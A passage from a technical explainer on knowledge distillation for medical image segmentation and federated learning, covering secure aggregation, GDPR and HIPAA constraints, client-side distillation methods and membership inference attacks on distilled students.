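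SAM 2 added video and SAM 3 added finding every instance of a named concept, so their students have more to learn. *EfficientSAM3* (Zeng, Jiang and Zhang, 2025) first distils the encoder on a large image collection, then the memory that tracks objects between frames on videos, and finally the whole network on SAM 3's own training data. *MobileSAM2* (Jiang, 2026) describes a student of SAM 2 designed for phones, and *PicoSAM3* (2026) describes a student of SAM 3 small enough to run inside a camera sensor.

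A student with a narrow task can outperform such a teacher. *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation* (2026) reports average precision on Cityscapes, which measures how reliably a network finds and outlines individual objects. The adapted teacher scored 30.5. The student, which has 52 million parameters and is about 9% of the teacher's size, scored 32.2, and 33.9 after a final refinement stage.

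A broadly trained teacher can help a student more than a specialised one. In *Single-Channel Tissue Segmentation via Cross-Modal Distillation from Foundation Models* (2026), students with 1.5 to 27 million parameters gained about 12 Dice points on microscope images of tissue when distilled from SAM, a general segmentation model. They consistently gained less from CellSAM, which is made for cells.

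### Small organs and thin boundaries

Medical scans make two problems worse. An organ may fill a tiny part of the scan, and a small error in its outline lowers the Dice score far more for a small organ than for a large one. If a network draws a square region one pixel too far to the left, the Dice score is 0.975 for a square 40 pixels wide but 0.75 for one 4 pixels wide.

Lan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo-KD*, examined BTCV, a public set of 30 labelled abdominal CT scans with 13 organs. The background takes up 95.5% of the voxels, the liver 2.45%, and most other organs less than 1% each. A feature loss that treats all voxels equally therefore mostly trains the student to copy the teacher's features for the background. They divided each voxel's loss by the number of voxels $N_r$ in its region $r$. Leaving out some further weights, the loss is

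$$L_{\text{region}} = \sum_{r}\frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{i \in \Omega_r}\big\|f^t_i - g(f^s_i)\big\|^2$$

where $\Omega_r$ is the set of voxels in the region and $g$ converts the student's features to the teacher's size. If the background has 955,000 voxels and an adrenal gland has 500, each gland voxel counts 1,910 times as much as a background voxel. A second loss matches a summary of the context across the whole scan.

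The teacher was nnU-Net, a standard medical segmentation network that configures itself for each dataset. The student had the same layers with a quarter of the channels, which cut the parameters from 141 million to 9 million and the time per scan from 10.4 to 3.4 seconds. The researchers trained on 24 scans and validated on 6. The table gives Dice scores for some of the organs and the mean over all 13:

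| Organ | Teacher | Student alone | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 97.33% | 96.11% | 96.97% |
| Spleen | 96.39% | 89.30% | 95.94% |
| Stomach | 87.16% | 74.97% | 89.83% |
| Pancreas | 84.51% | 81.19% | 80.72% |
| Gallbladder | 73.84% | 58.82% | 75.57% |
| Left adrenal gland | 77.40% | 71.66% | 76.91% |
| Right adrenal gland | 72.94% | 66.79% | 71.26% |
| Mean of 13 organs | 85.64% | 80.38% | 85.01% |

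Distillation closed 88% of the gap in mean Dice. Lan and colleagues say that small structures, including the pancreas, gained most, but the pancreas score fell slightly and the much larger stomach gained almost 15 points. Six scans are too few to establish such differences between organs, especially as the researchers also used them to choose the best version of each network. Their brain tumour results are more reliable because they come from about 250 validation scans. Distillation raised the mean Dice on that task from 89.55% to 91.09%, compared with 91.65% for the teacher.

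*From Performance to Practice* (2026), which also used BTCV, supports the general pattern. It found that segmentation of small or faint structures worsens most when a network shrinks and improves most with distillation.

Dice barely reflects how far a wrong boundary strays, so researchers often also use the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance. About 95% of the points on one outline lie within this distance of the other. On BTCV it was 4.66 mm for the teacher and 15.19 mm for the student trained alone. *ReCo-KD* gives 8.89 mm for the distilled student in one table and 6.10 mm in another, so distillation clearly improved the boundaries, but by an uncertain amount. On the CT scans in *Multi-Dataset Cross-Domain Knowledge Distillation for Unified Medical Image Segmentation, Classification, and Detection* (2026), most of the benefit of distillation came from better boundaries.

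The choice among the structured losses mattered little on BTCV, where structured distillation reached 84.53%, channel-wise distillation 84.44% and class prototypes 84.28%. The FitNets loss reached only 82.86%, and on brain tumours it left the student worse than no distillation. It had succeeded on street scenes, and perhaps does worse on medical scans because so much of each scan is background.

Different teachers can also be better at different organs or parts of a scan. In *Task-Performance Routing for Multi-Teacher Distillation in CT Medical Image Segmentation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to the teacher with the lower error in each difficult region. Their student models reached Dice scores of 65.40% and 68.25% on a pancreas dataset, about one point above the corresponding combinations of teachers.

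Ullah, Abbas and Nabi (2026) found almost no benefit from distillation when labels were plentiful. In *Ultra-Lightweight 3D Medical Image Segmentation via Knowledge Distillation in Label-Scarce Domains*, they trained a student 145 times smaller than its teacher and averaged three runs. With all the training labels, distillation changed Dice by +0.24 points for the spleen, −0.29 for the hippocampus and +0.01 for brain tumours. The tumour result is unsurprising, because the student scored 88.95% without distillation, slightly above the teacher's 88.88%. When the student had 5% or 10% of the 876 labelled tumour scans, distillation added 1.8 and 1.7 points respectively.

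The hippocampus result conflicts with *ReCo-KD*, where distillation raised a different small student from 87.72% to 88.93%. The networks, losses and data splits all differed, so neither result disproves the other. For a clinic with few labelled scans, a teacher trained on data from five hospitals offers the larger benefit.

### The images these losses need

Most of these losses compare parts of an image with each other, so the image has to contain a realistic arrangement of objects. A student can't learn where the liver ends from pair-wise similarities if the image contains no liver, and a discriminator needs examples of plausible anatomy. Prototypes and region weights also need a label for every voxel, though the teacher's predictions could replace missing labels. Cutting scans into small, shuffled patches would hide more about each patient but destroy the relations the student is supposed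 to learn.

Whole scans are also the hardest images to share. A head scan, for example, includes the shape of the patient's face, which could identify the patient. The teacher's output is sensitive too, because a segmentation map traces the patient's organs and contains far more data than a diagnosis.

Pixel-wise soft targets have the fewest requirements, since they need neither labels nor matching network designs. Results with the 20,000 extra street photographs suggest that they can work well on new images of the right kind. For common organs, a server could try them on public datasets such as BTCV. There may be no public scans of a rare growth, in which case the federation would have to distil inside the hospitals or generate synthetic scans.

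## Why distillation on the server conflicts with federated privacy

A federation's server has a trained teacher and plenty of computing power, but no scans. How much this matters depends on what the hospitals have promised their patients, because "privacy" can refer to at least three demands.

Locality means raw data stays with the client that holds it. Aggregate-only access means the server sees the sum or average of what the clients send, but never any single client's contribution. Bounded inference limits what anyone can work out about a person from what the federation releases, including the finished model. Meeting one demand doesn't guarantee the others. A hospital that trains a model alone keeps its scans local, but an attacker might still reconstruct some of them from the published model. A central database breaks locality, but its owner could publish only results that reveal very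 little about any patient.

Keeping data local has practical value because a federation has no central store for a thief to copy. Freire and colleagues note that breaches exposed more than 133 million healthcare records in 2023. But about 30 of the 51 studies they reviewed relied only on keeping data local for privacy, and ordinary federated averaging provides no other protection.

### What one update gives away

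The server has both the weights it sent to a hospital and the weights the hospital sent back, so it can subtract one from the other. In the simplest case, the difference contains the scan the hospital trained on.

Suppose the network's first layer connects every pixel $x_j$ to every unit $i$, and the hospital takes one training step on one scan. The unit computes $z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j + b_i$. Write $\delta_i$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $z_i$. The gradients are then

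$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\,x_j \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i$$

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the pixel $x_j$. For a scan with four pixels of 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and $\delta_i = -0.5$, the weight gradients are −0.10, −0.45, −0.20 and −0.05, and the bias gradient is −0.5, so four divisions recover the scan. The size of the training step multiplies both gradients and cancels out, so the server doesn't need it.

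When the batch contains several scans, the same division gives a weighted blend of them. But if a unit responds to only one scan, its $\delta_i$ is zero for the others, and the division returns that scan exactly.

Convolutional networks use the same weights at every position, so simple division no longer works. An attacker can instead start with a random image, compute the update it would cause, and keep adjusting the image until that update matches the real one. The attack gets harder when a hospital trains on many scans for many steps before sending its update.

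The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS's *Federated Learning* (2025), written with the Spanish data protection authority, describes reconstruction of training data as complicated, successful for only a fraction of the data, and perhaps impossible in most cases. But it also warns against assuming that updates are anonymous. With text, a phone's latest update can sometimes reveal individual words its owner typed, as Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*.

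### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the average of the hospitals' weights, so it has no need to see each hospital's weights separately. Bonawitz's group at Google designed a protocol, secure aggregation, that gives it the total and hides the parts. Each pair of clients $u$ and $v$ agrees on a secret random number $s_{u,v}$ for every weight. One client adds this number to its weight and the other subtracts it:

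$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R$$

Here $x_u$ is the client's true value, $y_u$ is what it sends, and "mod $R$" means that the count wraps round to zero at $R$, as a clock does at twelve. Suppose three hospitals hold the values 4, 7 and 2, with $R=100$. The first and second share the mask 31, the first and third share 58, and the second and third share 12:

| Hospital | True value | Calculation | Value sent |
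|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 + 31 + 58 | 93 |
| B | 7 | 7 − 31 + 12 | 88 |
| C | 2 | 2 − 58 − 12 | 32 |
| Total | 13 | | 213, or 13 mod 100 |

Each value a hospital sends looks random, but every mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is correct. Model weights aren't whole numbers, so hospitals first convert them to integers within a fixed range, as in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026). For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its model weights by its number of scans before masking them.

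If hospital C loses its connection before sending anything, its masks remain in the other hospitals' values and make the total wrong. To prepare for this, each hospital splits the key that generates its masks into shares and distributes them among the hospitals. Any group of hospitals above a set size can rebuild the key, but a smaller group learns nothing from its shares. If C drops out, the server collects enough shares to rebuild C's masks and remove them from the total.

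This repair creates a new risk if C was merely slow, because its masked update may arrive after the server has worked out its masks, and the server could then unmask it. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) describes a solution in which each client adds a second mask that it creates itself. The other clients help the server remove either the shared masks of a client that dropped out or the personal mask of one that stayed, but never both for the same client. A dishonest server could still try to get both by telling some clients that C had left and others that it had stayed. To prevent this, a stricter version of the protocol has the clients sign and compare the list of clients that stayed.

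The protocol uses less than twice the traffic of sending the values openly. Bonawitz and colleagues calculated 1.73 times the traffic for 1,024 clients with about a million 16-bit values each, and 1.98 times for 16,384 clients with about 17 million each.

Secure aggregation shows the server only the combined update, but it doesn't limit what the server can infer from it. In the keyboard example, the server may still learn that someone in the group typed a certain word, though not who. Small federations are also more exposed. If four of the five hospitals pool their updates and know the total, they can subtract their share to find the fifth hospital's update.

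### The conflict, premise by premise

Even with secure aggregation, the server ends each round with a usable network, which can serve as a teacher. The case against distilling it there has four premises:

1. Distillation needs inputs on which the student can match the teacher.
2. The most useful inputs resemble the teacher's training data.
3. Only the clients hold such inputs.
4. The server is where the federation merges and compresses its models.

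If all four are true, the server needs data that locality denies it. Every way round the conflict rejects at least one of them.

The first premise holds for distillation itself, because the loss compares the two networks' outputs for the same input. The hospitals could avoid distillation by training a small network from the start with federated averaging, but that network would learn only from labels, without the benefit of a teacher.

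Some methods also avoid the need for shared inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, Mora, Tenison and colleagues describe FedDistill, in which each client sends only its model's average output for each class. The server averages these outputs across clients and sends the results back. A hospital then uses the "malignant" average as an extra target for all its malignant scans. Such targets can't show that one growth looks more benign than another, and similar targets gave only about half the usual gain in experiments by Tang's group. The averages can also reveal private information, because a hospital with only one malignant scan would be sending the model's output for that patient.

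A public proxy set can resemble the training data to varying degrees, and it is a reasonable choice for some tasks. Food photographs, for example, worked well for CIFAR-10 but badly for pet breeds. Freire and colleagues give three reasons why a public set may fail: its images may differ too much from the private ones, it may be legal in one country but break the rules in another, and for a rare disease there may be no public set at all.

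Only the clients hold the hospitals' own scans, but the server may have access to similar images that are also suitable for distillation. It might have scans from volunteers, or it could synthesise images using the teacher's weights. Freire and colleagues therefore use the term "non-private" for any data that everyone in the federation may see, of which public data is only one kind. Of the studies they reviewed, 77% used generated, synthetic or hybrid proxy sets.

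By convention, the server compresses the model, because it has the most computing power and needs to do the job only once. It could instead send the teacher and an untrained student to the hospitals, let each train the student on its own scans, and average the resulting students. This keeps the scans at the hospitals, but every hospital then has to run the large teacher as well as train the small student.

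The argument also assumes that a server can't use data without seeing it. Encryption can sometimes make that false.

### What the server needs for each method

*Federated Distillation* (Li, Gou and colleagues, 2024) groups distillation methods by whether they copy outputs, features, weights or relations between examples. Privacy also depends on which inputs the copied information describes. A teacher's output for a public photograph reveals much less about a patient than its output for that patient's scan.

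The table lists what the server must have. The first two rows are ordinary distillation from the federation's shared network, and the others are methods that Mora and colleagues surveyed. "Computed" means the server runs the networks itself, and "sent" means the clients supply the values.

| Method | Inputs | Labels | Outputs | Activations | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft targets | Transfer set | Optional | Computed | – | Shared network's |
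| Feature mimicking | Transfer set | Optional | Optional | Computed | Shared network's |
| FedDF | Public or synthetic | – | Computed | – | Each client's |
| CFD | Public | – | Sent, for public inputs | – | – |
| FedAD | Public | – | Sent, for public inputs | Attention maps sent, for public inputs | – |
| FedDistill | – | – | Sent, averaged by class | – | – |
| FedGKT | – | Sent, for private inputs | Sent, for private inputs | Sent, for private inputs | – |
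| FedFTG | Synthetic | Number per class | Computed | – | Each client's |
| FedGKD (distils on clients) | – | – | – | – | Clients' average |

Secure aggregation works only when the server needs just a total. It works with FedGKD, and it could also combine predictions for public images, because the server needs only the sum of the hospitals' outputs for each image. FedDF needs the separate networks, because the server runs each one on the transfer set and averages their predictions. The server can therefore see each hospital's network, although the training data stays at the hospital.

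### Sending features instead of images

FedGKT seems to avoid the need to send images. Each client trains a small network and, for every local example, sends the server that network's feature maps, its predictions and the correct label. The server feeds the feature maps into a larger network. The scans stay in the hospitals, so the method meets the literal requirement of locality.

But features can contain nearly everything in the image. Suppose a patch has two pixels, 0.2 and 0.9, and a layer applies three filters to it. One adds the pixels and gives 1.1. Another subtracts the second pixel from the first and gives −0.7, which the network sets to zero, as many networks do with negative values. The third subtracts the first pixel from the second and gives 0.7. The server receives 1.1, 0 and 0.7. It can work out both pixels exactly from the sum and the difference, even though the network replaced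 one of the three values with zero.

Real layers often produce far more numbers than they receive. The hint layer in Balachandran and Prashant's experiments, for example, produces nearly 43 activations for every pixel value in a photograph. This shows that a change of format can't be relied on to hide anything, though it doesn't prove that the image is recoverable, since many activations may be redundant or zero.

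Instead of solving the equations, an attacker who can run the same layers on public images can collect pairs of features and images and train a second network to turn features back into images. In federated averaging, the server has the weights to do this. In FedGKT, each client keeps its small network to itself, which makes the attack harder, but the protection then depends on those weights staying secret.

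Later layers usually reveal less detail about the image. ResNet-50's final 2,048 features are averages over positions in the image, so they lose much of the information about where things are. At four bytes each, they still take up 8 kilobytes, enough to store a small compressed photograph. They are also more closely tied to the diagnosis than earlier features are, and the diagnosis may be more sensitive than the image.

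Secure aggregation can't protect these uploads because the server trains on each scan's features separately and couldn't use a sum over scans from five hospitals. FedGKT also sends the labels openly, so the server would learn that a particular record is labeled malignant even if it could never reconstruct the scan.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the research institute has its own 5,000 scans, from volunteers who agreed to this use. It can run the teacher on them and train the student without asking the hospitals for anything. This satisfies locality and works with secure aggregation, because it requires only the shared network. It is probably the best arrangement when the volunteers resemble the hospitals' patients, but volunteers may be healthier or come from a single city. The arrangement also does not provide bounded inference for the hospitals' patients, because traces of their scans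 can still reach the student through the teacher's outputs.

Suppose the institute has no scans and asks each hospital to upload a random 1% of its scans once. The federation in the earlier example has 10,000 scans, so 100 would leave the hospitals. Those 100 patients would entirely lose the protection of having their scans stay at the hospital, while nothing would change for the other 9,900. The upload also can't be undone, because the server may have made copies.

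Such a small sample may not help much with rare diseases. If one scan in 200 shows a certain growth, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing none. The student could still learn something about the growth from other scans, as Hinton's student learned about the missing 3, but that is a risky basis for a diagnosis. The hospitals could deliberately include more patients with the growth, but people with rare conditions are among the easiest to identify. Asking a few hundred patients for consent would be better, and would turn this case into the previous one.

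In the last case, the hospitals encrypt their scans and keep the key. With homomorphic encryption, the server can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It could in principle run the teacher, train the student and return an encrypted student for the hospitals to decrypt. The scans would leave the hospitals, but the server couldn't read them. That counts as locality if the hospitals promised that nobody outside would see the data, but not if they promised that it would never leave.

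Distilling a large teacher on encrypted three-dimensional scans takes too much computation to be practical. Secure aggregation is fast because it only adds numbers. Distillation requires billions of multiplications for each image, along with operations such as softmax that are awkward to perform on encrypted numbers, and repeats them many thousands of times. Even if this became practical, the decrypted student would have the same weights, apart from rounding, as one trained openly on the same scans. Anyone who used it could learn just as much about the patients, so encryption alone doesn't provide bounded inference.

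### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a hospital to share scans in some circumstances. It applies to personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Any lawful use must have a specific purpose (purpose limitation) and involve only data that is adequate, relevant and necessary for that purpose (data minimisation).

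The workarounds also matter legally. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), an organisation that relies on its "legitimate interest" to use personal data must show that no less intrusive way would serve the same purpose. If distillation inside the hospitals, or on synthetic scans, works nearly as well, an institute will find it hard to show that it needs to upload even 1% of the real scans.

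In the same opinion, the EDPB concludes that a trained model is not always anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in its weights. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries are both insignificant. The assessment must cover all the means that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

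Developers can support a claim that a model is anonymous by limiting the personal data they train on, using techniques such as differential privacy, and testing the model against known attacks, including membership inference and reconstruction. But the EDPB cautions that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested.

Keeping the records at each hospital therefore doesn't settle whether the updates, the teacher or the student are personal data. The EDPS makes the same point about federated learning, and recommends assessing each case separately. The student may face a stricter assessment than the teacher, because the teacher can stay on one server with a few authorised users, while any clinic, and possibly any attacker, could get hold of the student. The EDPB expects authorities to take this difference in exposure into account.

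In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) sets a different standard. A hospital can de-identify records by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, most dates, and full-face photographs and comparable images, or by having a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA's privacy rule no longer restricts the resulting data. *Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) calls the point of the process "legal rather than technical".

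An American institute might therefore be able to collect de-identified chest scans, in which case clients would not be the only ones with suitable inputs. Head scans are harder to de-identify because software can reconstruct a face from them. The hospitals may also have promised more than the law requires, and de-identification does not guarantee a limit on what someone can infer from the scans.

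### Changes in 2026

The main rules in Europe are under revision, but the GDPR's definition of personal data has not changed. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). They will next negotiate with the European Parliament.

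The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover companies that collect text and images online, not hospitals. But they suggest considering synthetic data before collecting any personal data, and a regulator could ask the same of an institute that wants to use real scans as a transfer set.

The other draft, on anonymisation, could matter more for federated learning. According to *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026), the draft treats the same data as anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. The draft was open for comments until 30 October 2026. If the final version keeps this approach, a hospital's features could be personal data for a server that has the network needed to reverse them, but perhaps not for one that doesn't. There would be a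 stronger case for treating a single masked update as anonymous for the server, because it looks like random numbers without the masks.

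## Distilling on the client, and what the student still reveals

The hospitals can use distillation without sharing their scans if they do it themselves. Their own scans are the best transfer set available, and the server only has to average weights. Each hospital can distil its own large model into a small one and send that to the server, or the server can send all the hospitals a shared teacher. Either way, the network that leaves the hospital may still reveal information about the scans.

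### Sending a small model to the server

*FedKD* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives each client a large network that stays on the client and a small one that all the clients share. In each round, both networks learn from the client's labelled data and from each other's predictions. The client then sends the small network's update to the server, which averages all the clients' updates and returns the result. The large network is the better teacher because it has more capacity, but it also learns from the small one, which brings in what the other clients have learned.

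Early in training, both networks make many mistakes, and copying them would do harm. FedKD therefore divides the distillation loss by the two networks' losses on the correct label $y$:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \frac{D_{KL}(p^t\,\|\,p^s)}{H(y,p^t)+H(y,p^s)}$$

Here $p^t$ and $p^s$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. If the teacher gives the correct class 0.9 and the student gives it 0.8, the denominator is 0.33, which roughly triples the weight on distillation. If they give it 0.2 and 0.1, the denominator is 3.9, which cuts the weight to about a quarter.

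The main test was predicting which news articles people would click, with the training data split at random among four clients. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a clicked article above one that the reader ignored:

| Method | AUC | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, one client's data | 68.8% | – |
| Large network, pooled data | 71.0% | – |
| Large network, federated averaging | 70.9% | 2.05 GB |
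| Four-layer network, federated averaging | 69.6% | 0.69 GB |
| FedKD with a four-layer student | 71.0% | 0.19 GB |

The AUC in the last row is for the large networks, because Wu and colleagues use those for the final predictions. The small network did slightly worse, so the table slightly overstates the performance an institute would get from a small model for clinics. The data were also split randomly, so the result doesn't show how well the method handles uneven data.

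FedKD cuts traffic elevenfold, about threefold by sharing a smaller network and the rest by compressing its updates. Each client splits its update into smaller matrices, which the server multiplies back together before averaging. The clients also encrypt their updates, since gradients can reveal training data. Secure aggregation would hide each client's update from the server, but it can only add, so it couldn't multiply a client's matrices back together. Clients that used it would have to send uncompressed updates.

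Nguyen, Wang and Ku (2026), in *FedeKD*, split each round into two stages. Each client first freezes its large private model and trains a small model to copy its outputs on local data. The server averages the small models and sends the average back. Each private model then learns from labels and from the averaged small model, with less weight on examples where the two disagree. The measure of disagreement is

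$$E(x) = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big)}{H(p)+H(q)}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities and $H(p)$ and $H(q)$ are their entropies. Dividing by the entropies makes a contradiction between two confident models count for more than one between two unsure models. An example with average disagreement for its batch gets a weight of 0.5. One that is two standard deviations above the average gets 0.12.

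This protects clients from learning things from other clients that would make them less accurate. With six clients and a very uneven split of CIFAR-10, federated averaging made clients 55 percentage points less accurate on their own data than training alone, while FedeKD made them only 0.3 points less accurate. The comparison puts federated averaging at a disadvantage, because it had only five rounds to produce one model for clients with very different classes.

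However, FedeKD's clients gained little from taking part. In 11 of 12 classification settings, their private models were on average slightly less accurate than if the clients had trained alone. On tasks with numerical answers, the private models did slightly better in five of six settings, but by less than the variation between runs. These figures don't show how well the averaged small model would work in a clinic.

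### Sending a teacher to the hospitals

Hospitals often label different structures for segmentation. One may have outlined only livers and another only kidneys. The first hospital's labels mark kidneys as background, so training on them makes the shared network forget what it learned about kidneys from the second.

*Conditional Distillation for Federated Learning with Partially Labeled Data* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents ConDistFL, a method designed for this problem. At the start of each round, the server sends the shared network to each hospital, which freezes one copy as the teacher and trains another using two losses.

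The first loss uses the hospital's labels. It adds the probabilities of the background and all unlabelled organs and scores only the total, so the network can recognise a kidney in the liver hospital's scans without being penalised.

The second loss uses the teacher to fill in the missing organs. If $F$ is the set of classes the hospital has labelled, the method converts the probability of each other class $i$ to

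$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{1-\sum_{j \in F} p_j}$$

This is the probability of class $i$ if the voxel doesn't belong to any labelled class. Suppose the teacher gives a voxel at the liver hospital probabilities of 0.2 for liver, 0.2 for background, 0.5 for pancreas and 0.1 for spleen. Dividing the last three by their sum, 0.8, gives 0.25, 0.625 and 0.125. The teacher's liver probability is left out, so it can't conflict with the radiologists' labels. The local network learns to match the converted probabilities.

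To better tolerate the teacher's mistakes, the method counts an unlabelled tumour as part of the organ containing it and skips voxels that either the labels or the teacher assign to a labelled class. A temperature of 0.5 sharpens the teacher's probabilities. The weight on the second loss grows from 0.01 to 1 during training, to give the shared network time to become a useful teacher.

Wang and colleagues tested ConDistFL with four clients on abdominal CT scans, where each client had labels for one organ and, except for the spleen, its tumours. They also tested it on chest X-rays, and there they scored some structures that a client had never labelled in training. The table gives mean Dice:

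| Method | Abdominal CT | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each client | 81.67% | 94.56% |
| Federated averaging | 80.91% | 82.81% |
| ConDistFL | 82.35% | 94.89% |

The advantage over federated averaging was largest for the unlabelled structures. One client had labels only for left lungs, and on its images the score for right lungs rose from 66.89% to 96.74%. The gains over four separate networks are small, but this approach needs only one. On 300 CT scans from outside the federation, the two refinements together raised the mean from 83.75% to 86.35%.

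On the CT scans, ConDistFL took about 10% more computing time than federated averaging and generated the same traffic. It also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only an average. But the teacher and student are the same size, so the hospitals would still have to distil the finished network to get a small one.

### Was this scan in the training data?

In all three methods, the network that leaves the hospital has trained on private data. Many researchers have nevertheless proposed distillation as a privacy measure, reasoning that a student that learns from a teacher's answers has less contact with the teacher's training data. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a scan tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether the model trained on it. If the hospitals trained the model only on cancer patients, a correct "yes" reveals that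 the patient has cancer. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of data leakage and describes attacks that recover the record itself as stronger.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of the training examples or a new example from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of example it received, which a random guess gets right half the time.

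The simplest attack labels an example a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, this attack was right about 60% of the time, but it was no use for identifying members. It was right about only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, because some images are so easy that any model has a low loss on them, whether or not it was trained on them. The attack was always right about the 1% with the highest losses, which it labeled non-members.

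The likelihood-ratio attack allows for this by judging each example against its own history:

1. Train many "shadow" models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the example and half don't.
2. Record the probability $p$ that each shadow model gives the correct class, and convert it to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which roughly follows a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that saw the example and another to those that didn't.
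4. Query the target model and divide the height of the first curve at its answer by the height of the second.

Suppose that, for one scan, the converted values average 6 among models trained on it and 3 among models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the target model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.995, its converted value is 5.29. That value is about 11 times as likely if the scan was in the training data as if it wasn't. For an easier scan, on which both groups average 5.3, the same probability would not help determine whether the scan was in the training data.

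The likelihood-ratio attack had an average accuracy of 63.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 59.4% for the simple attack. The difference is much clearer in the true-positive rate (the share of members identified) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged as members). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood-ratio attack identified 8.4% of members and the simple attack identified almost none. In a test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the likelihood-ratio attack would identify 84 members and wrongly flag about one non-member.

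An attack's average accuracy can hide how much it reveals about a few people. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses about the rest with one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but among 10,000 patients, the first exposes ten with certainty, while the second reveals almost nothing about anyone.

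False positives matter even more when members are rare. If only 1,000 of 100,000 people tested were members, the likelihood-ratio attack would correctly flag 84 of them but also wrongly flag 99 non-members. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes this attack as the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models.

### What gets through to the student

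Jagielski and colleagues adapted the likelihood-ratio attack to students that had not been trained on the private data. They tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, Wikipedia text, shopping records and Texas hospital records. For CIFAR-10, the teacher was trained on 30,000 images and the student on 14,725 others. In the stronger version of the attack, each shadow run trained a new teacher and then distilled a student from it.

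On average, distillation made the attack less successful, but some examples gained little protection. The researchers measured, over more than 1,000 models, how often the attack was right about each example. For 5% of the examples, distillation lowered this figure by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on the shopping records and 4 on the hospital records. Examples that were easy to identify from the teacher also tended to be easy to identify from the student.

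To find out how the information got through, they tried an attack that used only predictions on the student's training images. In their best-known example, the private image is a red parrot. From predictions on ten other images, the attack inferred with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's data. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red tones, and a teacher trained on the parrot rated them as slightly more bird-like. Few images were as exposed as the parrot, since at a false-positive rate of 0.01% this indirect attack identified only about 0.1% of the images in the teacher's training data.

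When the researchers put near-copies of the teacher's images back into the student's training set, the attack became more accurate for the images that had copies. Two scans of the same patient, one in a hospital's private data and one in a public collection, might have a similar effect.

### How much the student can leak

If a student learns about the private data only through its teacher, it can't reveal more than the teacher does. Let $M$ be whether a certain scan was in the teacher's training data, $T$ the teacher and $S$ the student. The data processing inequality is

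$$I(M;S) \le I(M;T)$$

where $I(M;S)$, the mutual information, measures how much the student reveals about $M$. The reason is simple. Anyone who has the teacher can distil a student from it and attack that student, so every attack on the student is also available against the teacher. If the best possible attack on the teacher finds 8% of members at a given false-positive rate, no attack on the student can find more than 8% at that rate.

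The inequality doesn't make the leak any smaller, because an attack on the student may still find the whole 8%. The same holds if the inputs are synthetic images made from the teacher.

The limit also applies only to the best possible attack, so actual attacks don't always follow it. Jagielski and colleagues had more success attacking finished students than attacking the teacher's predictions on the transfer set, although the students had learned everything from those predictions. Training a student apparently combined faint clues that the attack on the predictions missed.

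In client-side distillation, the student could reveal things that the teacher doesn't, because it can also learn directly from the private data. FedKD's small network, for example, learns from the hospital's scans and labels as well as from the teacher. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which the student's own training images were private. Even attackers who didn't know the teacher and had to train a substitute identified up to 1% of those images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times what guessing would achieve.

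When the teacher and student trained on the same images, giving more weight to the teacher's outputs and less to the labels made the attack slightly stronger. The researchers attribute this to distillation reinforcing what the teacher has already memorised.

### Text that a student can recite

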